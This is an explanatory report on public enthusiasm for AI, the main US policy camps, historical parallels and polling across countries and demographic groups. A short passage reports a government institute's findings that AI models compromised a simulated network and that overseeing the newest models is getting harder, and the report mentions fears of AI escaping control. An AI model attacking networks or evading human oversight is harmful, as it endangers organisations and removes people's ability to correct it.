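# Public enthusiasm for AI and the influence of technological optimism on AI policy

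## What are AI enthusiasm and techno-optimism?

AI enthusiasm is a favourable feeling or expectation about artificial intelligence (AI), which includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers measure it mostly through opinion surveys. Techno-optimism is the broader view that technology in general makes, or will make, the world substantially better, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Both attitudes are relevant to government because much of AI policy involves deciding how far to trust promised benefits when the possible harms are uncertain.

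### Four attitudes

In public debate, people tend to conflate four things: enjoying using AI, expecting it to do good, being optimistic about technology in general (techno-optimism), and wanting few rules for the industry.

Use and expectation come apart most visibly. About half of American adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center. Yet only 16% expected AI to affect society for the better over the next 20 years, and 40% expected it to do harm. Adults under 30 were gloomier than their elders, although younger people use the technology more. One reason is that people do not always choose to use it. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from July 2026, 31% of employed adults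 said that their job required AI, and 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about it. (Rutgers did not draw its sample at random, so its exact figures deserve less trust than Pew's.)

People who expect good from AI also don't always want few rules. Stone (2025), in *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, sorted Californians by their values and fears and found two similar groups, both mostly male, educated, in mid-career and very enthusiastic about AI. The "Market Optimists", 14% of the sample, feared that government oversight would stifle progress, while the "Hopeful Regulators", 23%, wanted enforceable rules so that the public would benefit. These percentages are rough because the boundaries of such groups depend on the researchers' choices, but national figures also show that many enthusiasts want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy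 Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 43% of Americans who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" said government had done too little to regulate it, and 53% said the amount was about right, so almost nobody in this group thought there was too much regulation. The group was small, about 90 people out of 1,330. Support for more regulation was still higher among those who expected a "very negative" impact, 83% of whom said government had done too little.

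Dana is a hypothetical radiographer in Ohio who enjoys using a chatbot to practise Spanish every evening. She expects AI to find drugs that chemists would have missed for decades. She is also a techno-optimist about most other things, and credits vaccines and cheap electricity with much of the difference between her life and her great-grandmother's. Yet she wants the law to make companies test powerful AI models and let outside auditors check the results before selling them. She sees no conflict between these views. Inspectors check her X-ray machine, and she thinks that is part of why patients agree to be X-rayed.

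Dana's case works because a view about rules also depends on a belief about how rules affect AI's benefits, which optimism alone does not supply. An optimist who thinks that one bad accident could set AI back by years has a reason to want testing, while an optimist who thinks that regulators mostly delay cures has a reason to oppose it. A person may also expect little good from AI and still doubt that new rules would help. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% of Americans said they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

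### AI in December 2026

AI systems now work as agents that plan and carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Results like that make large promises about science and medicine easier to believe, and medical research was the only one of seven fields in which most people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey (57%) expected AI to do good. But skill at long, hard problems is just as useful to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute, a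 government testing body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the same institute found that people are losing some of their ability to oversee the newest models.

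### The main camps

Most Americans don't belong to an organised camp on AI, but most of the people who write manifestos, fund campaigns and draft bills about it do. Four of these camps matter most.

Accelerationists hold that humanity should develop AI as fast as possible. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes how investors then popularised milder versions of its ideas, most famously in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). Accelerationists argue that if AI will save lives, people will die in every month that caution delays it. They also suspect that safety rules would protect large companies from small rivals and give governments a tool of control. Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024, but Justen finds the same outlook in the "Tech Right", the investors and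 officials who brought it into the second Trump administration.

A second camp worries about catastrophic risk. Its members think advanced AI could escape human control or help someone build terrible weapons, and many take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The camp's history suggests that its members don't dislike technology, although outsiders often assume they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined a techno-optimist mailing list called the Extropians as a teenager, and around 1998 he declared that the foundation of his ethics was to reach the "Singularity", a technological leap beyond human intelligence, as fast as possible. He later changed his mind about the danger and now wants AI development to stop. According to Justen, whose employer receives money from one of this camp's main funders, the typical safety advocate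 is still generally in favour of technology.

Researchers and activists in the third camp object to the biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid labour that AI already involves. The camp grew out of academic and company research in the mid-2010s, including work showing that facial recognition was less accurate for some races than for others. It has often quarrelled with the people worried about catastrophe. In March 2023, an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the letter's sharpest critics were researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society. These critics thought the letter drew attention away from existing harm and towards speculation.

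In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare these three camps as rival "sociotechnical imaginaries", widely shared pictures of a desirable future that institutions act on. They criticize all three for describing AI's course as more or less fixed, which leaves the public little to decide. Their evidence is thin for such a broad criticism, since they read only one text per camp and use Andreessen's manifesto to represent all accelerationists.

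That comparison leaves out the fourth camp, populists, who object to the industry's power. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides them into a left-wing group, with support from tech workers and teachers' unions, and a right-wing group within Donald Trump's movement. Gage says the left-wing group objects to who controls AI, not to the technology. On the right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports fears for children, workers and local communities. Populists have a large potential audience, because nearly six in ten Californians told Stone's team that corporations and the very rich would gain most from AI.

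Groupings like these are imprecise. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group allied with the Tech Right, but Brad Littlejohn, who advises the group, told The American Conservative that unconstrained AI development was like a runaway train. Some well-known people also fit none of the groups. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, important but slow enough in its effects for society to adapt.

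### What they dispute

People worried about catastrophe want developers to test dangerous models before release and outsiders to check the work. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* explains that California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans and independent audits and made developers liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A lighter California law took effect in January 2026, and a New York law follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety protocols, according to The Oxford Blue's *How did AI turn political*.

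A second dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. Accelerationists favour a single national standard and say that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Their opponents reply that Congress has passed no strong standard, so removing state laws would leave very little regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI, and in December Trump signed an order directing his administration to sue such states and withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, describe the order as, in effect, a gift to industry lobbyists. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% preferred the federal government to take the lead, but 65% said it had regulated too little, so support for federal rules does not imply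 support for weak ones.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, make the argument a local one. Accelerationists want many more of them built quickly. Populists of the left and the right join local residents in resisting them, often because of electricity bills. 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their own area, and 21% are in favour.

People also disagree about whether to slow AI down at all. Accelerationists oppose it, and the people most afraid of catastrophe are divided. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* divides them into those who accept voluntary commitments from companies and those who want binding standards like the ones drug makers face. Rivalry with China complicates every position. Slowing down looks reckless if the United States is in a race, but so does racing if the technology might escape control. The Internet Governance Project's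 *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that many of the leading players want to believe both premises. Justen notes that people in Washington invoke "beat China" to promote opposite policies, such as strict limits on chip exports and generous chip sales.

### Two earlier episodes of official optimism

American governments have bet on a new technology before, and people on every side of the AI debate use the results as evidence.

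Civilian nuclear power began with a promise from President Eisenhower (1953). In *Atoms for Peace*, his December 1953 speech to the United Nations, he said that the most destructive of forces could become "a great boon" and bring abundant electricity to regions that lacked it. The next year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The power industry immediately disliked the phrase, and one trade journal called it a delusion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* concludes that Strauss was speaking for himself.

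The policy that followed was more cautious than the slogan, but still optimistic. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and gave the AEC two jobs, to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) shows how having both jobs affected the AEC's judgement. In 1955 one commissioner warned that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the new industry. In 1956 the AEC's own expert committee found too little information to be sure that a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commissioners still approved construction by three votes to one, on the condition that the company resolve the open questions before operating the reactor. A year later Congress promised $500 million in accident cover for each reactor, on top of the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

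Yet optimism does not explain all of this. Walker and Wellock trace the urgency mostly to fear of falling behind other countries, especially the Soviet Union; an AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race" in 1953. Utilities, with their own money at stake, were hesitant. Critics of the AI industry see the episode as a case of oversold promises and a regulator with divided loyalties. In his manifesto, Andreessen draws the opposite lesson from what came later, and treats the failure to build nuclear plants on a large scale as a catastrophic mistake caused by precaution.

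Advocates of light AI regulation often cite US internet policy in the 1990s as a precedent. In its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), the Clinton White House predicted that the internet would empower citizens and revolutionise trade, with online commerce worth tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. It argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should encourage self-regulation and avoid new taxes. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles, and in 1998 Congress passed a moratorium on internet taxes that applied to the states.

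Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, urged Congress at a May 2025 hearing to take the same approach to AI that the United States took to the internet in the 1990s. He contrasted that approach with Europe's "command and control", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025). The internet industry did flourish in the United States, which supports his argument. Sceptics point out that Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy law, which Cruz's fellow Republican Jerry Moran regretted at the same hearing, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. An article in Lawfare adds that constraints on AI companies might raise public trust and so speed adoption. The 1997 document offers some support for that view. It said many businesses and consumers were wary of trading online because they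 lacked a predictable legal environment, and that self-regulation alone might not keep electronic payments safe.

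## How many people are enthusiastic about AI?

About one American in ten is more excited than concerned about AI, and about one in three expects it to do more good than harm. Both figures come from careful surveys in 2026, and they differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions. Surveys of other countries are hard to compare for the same reason.

### The American trend

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six surveys, the latest of which covered 3,488 adults in June 2026.

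| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of people who are enthusiastic about AI has halved since 2021. Opinion shifted abruptly, with concern rising 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and the figures have hardly moved since. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the drop from 10% to 9% over the past year may be due to chance.

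Pew also changed its wording after 2021. In the first survey it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that they learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. From 2022 it asked only about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Describing AI through tasks like recognising pictures may make it sound less threatening, so the new wording could explain some of the early fall from 18% to 15%. It can't explain the jump in 2023, because Pew used the same words before and after it.

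The more likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the December 2022 survey. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), by the polling company Ipsos, reports that attitudes in other countries also shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and have not changed much since.

### Five surveys compared

Pew's question is only one way to measure enthusiasm. Roser (2026) compared Pew's result with those of four other American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research site Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, meaning the pollsters drew people at random from the population. For one survey they phoned random numbers, and for the other four they questioned members of standing panels recruited at random, mostly by post.

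Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March phone survey that asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a similar question about AI's effects in general, but Gallup also let people answer that the good and the harm were equal. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,320 adults rated AI's likely impact on the country over ten years, from very positive to very negative. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll in which Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society.

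| Survey (2026) | What it asked about | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | More good or more harm in general | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | None | 55% |
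| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | None | 57% |

More people are negative than positive in every row, which matches Roser's title. But the positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and much of that variation depends on whether the pollster offered a middle answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, which didn't offer one, 34% said AI would do more good than harm, while only 9% told Pew, which did, that they were more excited than concerned.

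Those two questions differ in other ways too, since Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about an expectation. Gallup's question makes a fairer comparison with Quinnipiac's, because both concern good and harm, and Gallup also found only 9% on the positive side. The middle answer doesn't seem to draw equally from both camps, either. The positive share is 25 points higher at Quinnipiac than at Gallup, while the negative share is only 16 points higher. If the two samples are otherwise alike, then people who would choose the middle lean towards "good" somewhat more often than towards "harm" when they have to pick. A middle answer therefore makes opinion look more lopsided. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one at Gallup, and by less than two to one at Quinnipiac. (The comparison is rough, because the surveys took place in different months and Quinnipiac asked only about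 daily life.)

Survey questions can misstate enthusiasm for AI whether or not they offer a middle option. A woman who thinks AI will help her doctors about as much as it harms her children's schooling answers honestly when she picks the middle, and a pollster who makes her choose a side may record enthusiasm she barely feels. But a middle option also lets people who lean one way avoid thinking about the question.

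Between 2% and 8% of American adults are enthusiastic about AI if enthusiasm means a strongly favourable view, and a third or more are if a mildly favourable view is enough. In the ABC News poll, 2% of Americans called AI "extremely" good for society and 17% called it extremely bad. In Quinnipiac's poll, 6% were very excited about AI and 38% were very concerned. In Annenberg's survey, 8% expected a very positive impact and 21% a very negative one.

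Answers also depend on whether the question is about the respondent or society. In the ABC News poll, 50% of people said that AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. The share who said it was good was 16 points higher than the share in Quinnipiac's poll who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, even though neither pollster offered a middle answer. This is possibly because Quinnipiac asked about the future, and people who like the AI they use today may still fear what later AI will do.

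Roser's conclusion has the weakest support in polls that ask people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 respondents agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 37% disagreed, and 27% did neither. The two-point gap is within the margin of error of 3.2 points. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which probably raised the share who agreed. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any single poll figure, including the pessimistic ones.

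Two of the surveys also show a change that does not appear in Pew's series. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell only four points, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Quinnipiac's September poll found almost the same balance as in March, with 34% expecting more good and 53% more harm. The share expecting more harm in Gallup's polls rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. The main change since 2025 is that people without a firm view have become pessimists, while most of the optimists, who were already few, have remained optimistic.

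### Why Roser left out opt-in polls

Many of the AI polls in the news use opt-in panels, which anyone may join, often for a small reward. Roser excluded all such polls. As an example of what can go wrong, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

People who volunteer for these survey panels may differ from everybody else. Pollsters can weight their results to match the population in age or education, but they can't correct for differences they haven't measured. Some members also click through the questions carelessly to collect the reward.

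Careless answers distort estimates of small groups most, and AI enthusiasts are a small group. Suppose one respondent in ten picks at random among Pew's three answers, while the rest divide as respondents did in June 2026. The concerned share would fall from 52% to about 50%, while the excited share would rise from 9% to more than 11%, an increase of about a quarter.

Some opt-in polls do come close to random-sample polls, though. In a March 2026 opt-in poll by YouGov (2026), 16% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be positive, 27% equally positive and negative, and 47% negative. Annenberg's random panel, answering a similar question at about the same time, gave 17%, 32% and 42%. The similarity suggests that a good opt-in poll can get the general balance of opinion about right. It gives less reason to rely on such a poll for differences of two or three points, or for the views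 of a small group of enthusiasts.

### What Americans still expect to gain

People who are pessimistic about AI overall may still expect a lot of good from it. Most of Annenberg's respondents hoped for progress in medical research, the only one of 13 areas of life in which more people expected good than harm. Government services came next, with slightly more people expecting harm than good. Privacy came last, with 6% expecting good and 69% expecting harm.

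The public is less hopeful about AI in medical care than in medical research. Many people seem to want AI's discoveries without handing medical decisions over to it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 43% of Americans said AI would do more good than harm in health care, and 45% said it would do more harm than good. When asked to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human and the AI to read them together, and 3% would rely on the AI alone.

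Two polls from September 2026 found a similar mix of optimism and concern. YouGov's main finding is the title of its report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Its respondents came from an opt-in panel, according to YouGov's notes on the polls it runs with *The Economist*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

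The other autumn poll covered economic hopes. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults in October. The index combines six topics on a scale from 0 to 100, and the overall score was 41.8, on the negative side. Only economic growth had a positive balance, with people who thought AI would speed it up outnumbering those who thought it wouldn't by 10 points. On jobs, people who thought AI wouldn't create more outnumbered those who thought it would by 30 points. Berkowitz describes the method only as "online polling" and does not mention random selection, so these numbers deserve the same caution as YouGov's.

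In Annenberg's random sample, by contrast, 19% expected AI to have a positive impact on the economy and 38% a negative one. Differences between the Annenberg and CivicScience samples may explain part of the gap, but the two questions also measure different things. Output can grow while many people lose work, so someone who expects both could tell CivicScience that growth will speed up and tell Annenberg that the effect on the economy will be bad. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% thought it would lead to more.

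### The rest of the world

Enthusiasm looks much more common in the Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey that covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. The report's charts show the average responses by region.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
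| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that excitement and nervousness about AI are almost equally common on average across 32 countries, with 50% of people nervous. In Britain, 29% are excited and 62% are nervous, which is closer to North America than to the rest of Europe.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* draws on surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025 and 5,023 Americans in June 2025. Across the 25 countries, a median of 16% of adults were more excited than concerned about AI, 34% were more concerned than excited, and 42% felt both equally. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited.

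The gap exists mainly because Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, while Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern. Suppose a shopkeeper in Jakarta loves the AI tool that writes her advertisements but fears it will put her nephew out of work. Ipsos would count her as both excited and nervous. Pew would put her in the "equally" group, or among the concerned if her fear were stronger, and would not count her as an enthusiast either way. People like her must be common. In Asia-Pacific the two Ipsos shares add up to 116%, so on average at least 16% of people there said yes to both.

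The surveys agree more closely when Pew's middle group is included. Adding the 42% who are equally excited and concerned to the 16% who are mainly excited gives 58% who are at least as excited as they are concerned, which is not far from what Ipsos found. This is only a rough check, because medians do not strictly add up. But not everyone in Pew's middle group is excited in the ordinary sense. In the United States, the same sum gives 46%, but when Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, only 35% of Americans said they were even somewhat excited, while 80% were concerned. Some of the people who tell Pew they feel both equally probably feel little of either.

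The choice of countries does not explain most of the gap between the two surveys. Ipsos covered 22 of Pew's 25 countries, all except Greece, Kenya and Nigeria. It also covered ten that Pew did not, including New Zealand, and some of these may raise its regional averages. But both surveys covered all five of Pew's Asia-Pacific countries (Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea).

Ipsos published its results about a year after Pew's fieldwork, and opinion mostly moved against AI during that year. In 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. Australian opinion moved the same way over a longer period. When the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians to choose whether the benefits outweighed the risks or the reverse, 34% chose the benefits,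 down from 45% in 2024.

Sampling probably affects these results. Ipsos runs its Monitor mostly online, so in poorer countries it reaches people who are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, and by phone in most of the others. Pew's results suggest that an online sample would tilt toward excitement, since people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and people with less education were generally more concerned.

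Brazil may be an example. About half of Brazilians told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares in any country surveyed, although Latin America as a whole looks enthusiastic in the Ipsos figures. The results may also differ because the surveys ask about different things. Ipsos asks about products and services, which people can often choose whether to use, while Pew asks about AI's growing use in daily life, which is often outside their control.

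The two surveys agree more closely on how North America compares with other places. Americans were among the most concerned people in Pew's 25 countries, and North America is the most nervous and least excited of the Ipsos regions. The surveys are therefore more reliable for ranking places than for estimating what share of any one country is enthusiastic.

### General attitudes and specific decisions

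Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February–March and June–July 2026. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is fairly steady for a survey question, so these polls measure a real attitude and not just a passing mood. The share of Americans expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error.

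Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose 12 points to 61%, and support fell seven points to 14%, although people's view of AI in general stayed about the same.

The national surveys contain little information about the enthusiasts themselves. Nine per cent of Pew's latest sample is about 310 people, too few to divide reliably by age, party and occupation at once. Nationally, 9% of adults is more than 20 million people, and the surveys don't identify which of them run companies, fund campaigns or advise a president.

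## Why are some people and countries more enthusiastic than others?

Among Americans, men and people with high incomes are more likely than others to expect AI to do good. Young people used to be more excited about AI than other Americans, but they have lost most of that excitement. The differences between countries are larger. People in China and Southeast Asia are far more enthusiastic than people in North America, and researchers have not established why.

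### Sex, income and use

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. The table compares some of the groups in their survey. The rest of each group expected an equal mix of good and bad or weren't sure.

| Group | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect AI to be bad for society | Use chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | 36% | 50% |
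| Women | 11% | 43% | 47% |
| Upper income | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| Lower income | 14% | 40% | 41% |
| Ages 18–29 | 14% | 48% | 66% |
| Ages 65 and over | 15% | 35% | 23% |
| Republicans | 19% | 37% | 49% |
| Democrats | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| White adults | 15% | 43% | 46% |
| Asian adults | 30% | 24% | 70% |

Women are half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society, and this isn't because fewer of them use it. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap had closed by 2026, but women were still much less hopeful. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since 55% of men had heard a lot about AI, compared with 41% of women, and more men used chatbots every day.

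People with high incomes are more hopeful about AI's effect on society, and especially on themselves. Among them, 34% expected AI to be good for them personally, twice the share among people with low incomes. Self-interest could explain this, because a lawyer who works faster with AI has more to gain than a cashier whose job it might replace. But people with high incomes also tend to have more education and use AI more, and these figures don't separate the three influences.

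People who use AI are more positive about it than people who don't. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 62% of those who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all respondents. Using AI may make people more positive about it, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. Six in ten of the non-users in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using it, and about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Enthusiasm didn't grow between 2024 and 2026 even though more Americans took up chatbots, which suggests that use alone doesn't make people more positive.

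### How young Americans lost their excitement

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks down answers to its concerned-or-excited question by age. In 2021, young adults were the most excited and least concerned age group.

| Age | More excited, 2021 | More excited, 2024 | More excited, 2026 | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 |
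|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 25% | 19% | 11% | 31% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 14% | 12% | 34% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 7% | 8% | 41% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 11% | 4% | 4% | 43% | 59% | 59% |

Concern about AI rose among older Americans mainly between 2021 and 2023, while among adults under 30 it rose another 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Gallup found a similar change using a different question. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

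Fear for jobs is the most common explanation, but it can't be the whole one. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, that share also rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, yet the share who were mainly concerned about AI fell by nine points. Perhaps a 23-year-old is more frightened by the same forecast than a 62-year-old, who will have retired before most of the losses arrive. Young people have also lost trust in businesses. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a single year.

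Young adults are more positive than older people on some measures. YouGov (2026) found in February that they were more likely to trust AI. In YouGov's May poll, they were more likely to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to fear that it would replace jobs they depend on. In the table of groups above, the youngest and oldest adults are almost equally likely to expect AI to be good for society. The oldest are less pessimistic partly because more of them are unsure about AI's effect on society (21%, compared with 8% of adults under 30).

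### Democrats become the more worried party

For several years Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did, but *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that this gap had closed by 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. By 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In February they were six points more likely to expect AI to be bad for society, and in September YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

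The change of president in January 2025 probably explains part of this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, according to Gottfried and colleagues, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The parties had about the same confidence in AI companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly. The Washington Times (2026) connects the Republican shift with the Trump administration's support for AI and deregulation. Yet three-quarters of the rise in Democrats' concern had happened by 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Trump's return better explains why the parties moved in opposite directions after that.

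Republicans have become less alarmed than Democrats, but few of them are enthusiasts. In YouGov's May poll, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, a majority that must include many Republicans.

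These changes have made some of the older research out of date. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies on public attitudes, found that people were generally more positive about AI if they were young, educated or male, and it cited evidence that liberals were more positive than conservatives. The finding on sex still describes American opinion about AI's effect on society, but the findings on age and politics no longer do.

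### People who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. Most people assume the opposite. In four small polls the paper also reports, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who understood the technology.

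The first study compared 27 countries. It measured knowledge with an index of AI talent that combines the number of people with AI-related jobs, programming activity and course enrolments. It measured receptivity, or willingness to use AI, by averaging the shares of people who agreed with four statements in an Ipsos survey, such as that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Countries with twice the talent score of others had receptivity scores about six points lower, on average, on a 100-point scale. The difference was about four points after adjustment for life expectancy, schooling and income.

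The other six studies gave individuals a multiple-choice quiz of 17 or 25 questions about AI and compared their scores with their willingness to use AI.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change for each extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Would use a chatbot for four writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
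| 1,006 Americans | Prefer AI to a human for five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agree with the four Ipsos statements (1–7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Prefer AI to a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumers | Prefer AI to a human for ten tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the tasks |

The strength of the link varies a lot between studies. The published statistics imply that quiz scores account for about 10% of the differences between people in the survey of 1,006 Americans, but only about 0.5% in the study that used the Ipsos statements. The weak result matters here because the Ipsos statements are the closest measure to an ordinary opinion poll.

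Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. When an AI system writes a funny story, someone who knows little about the technology may assume it has a sense of humour and be amazed. Someone who knows how such systems learn patterns from text is less impressed. To test this, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical". People with lower scores agreed more and reported more awe, and these feelings statistically accounted for part of the link between scores and receptivity. This kind of evidence can't establish which came first, since people who already love using AI may also be quicker to call it magical.

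The last study in the table gives the theory better support. Tully and colleagues wrote ten pairs of tasks, each with one task that seems to need human qualities and one that doesn't. In journalism, for instance, the pair was writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts. Each participant judged only one kind of task. People who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do the tasks that seemed to need human qualities, while people who knew more were more willing to let it do the others. A general liking for technology among people who knew less would not explain this reversal. But the experiment varied the tasks, not what people knew, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them less enthusiastic about it.

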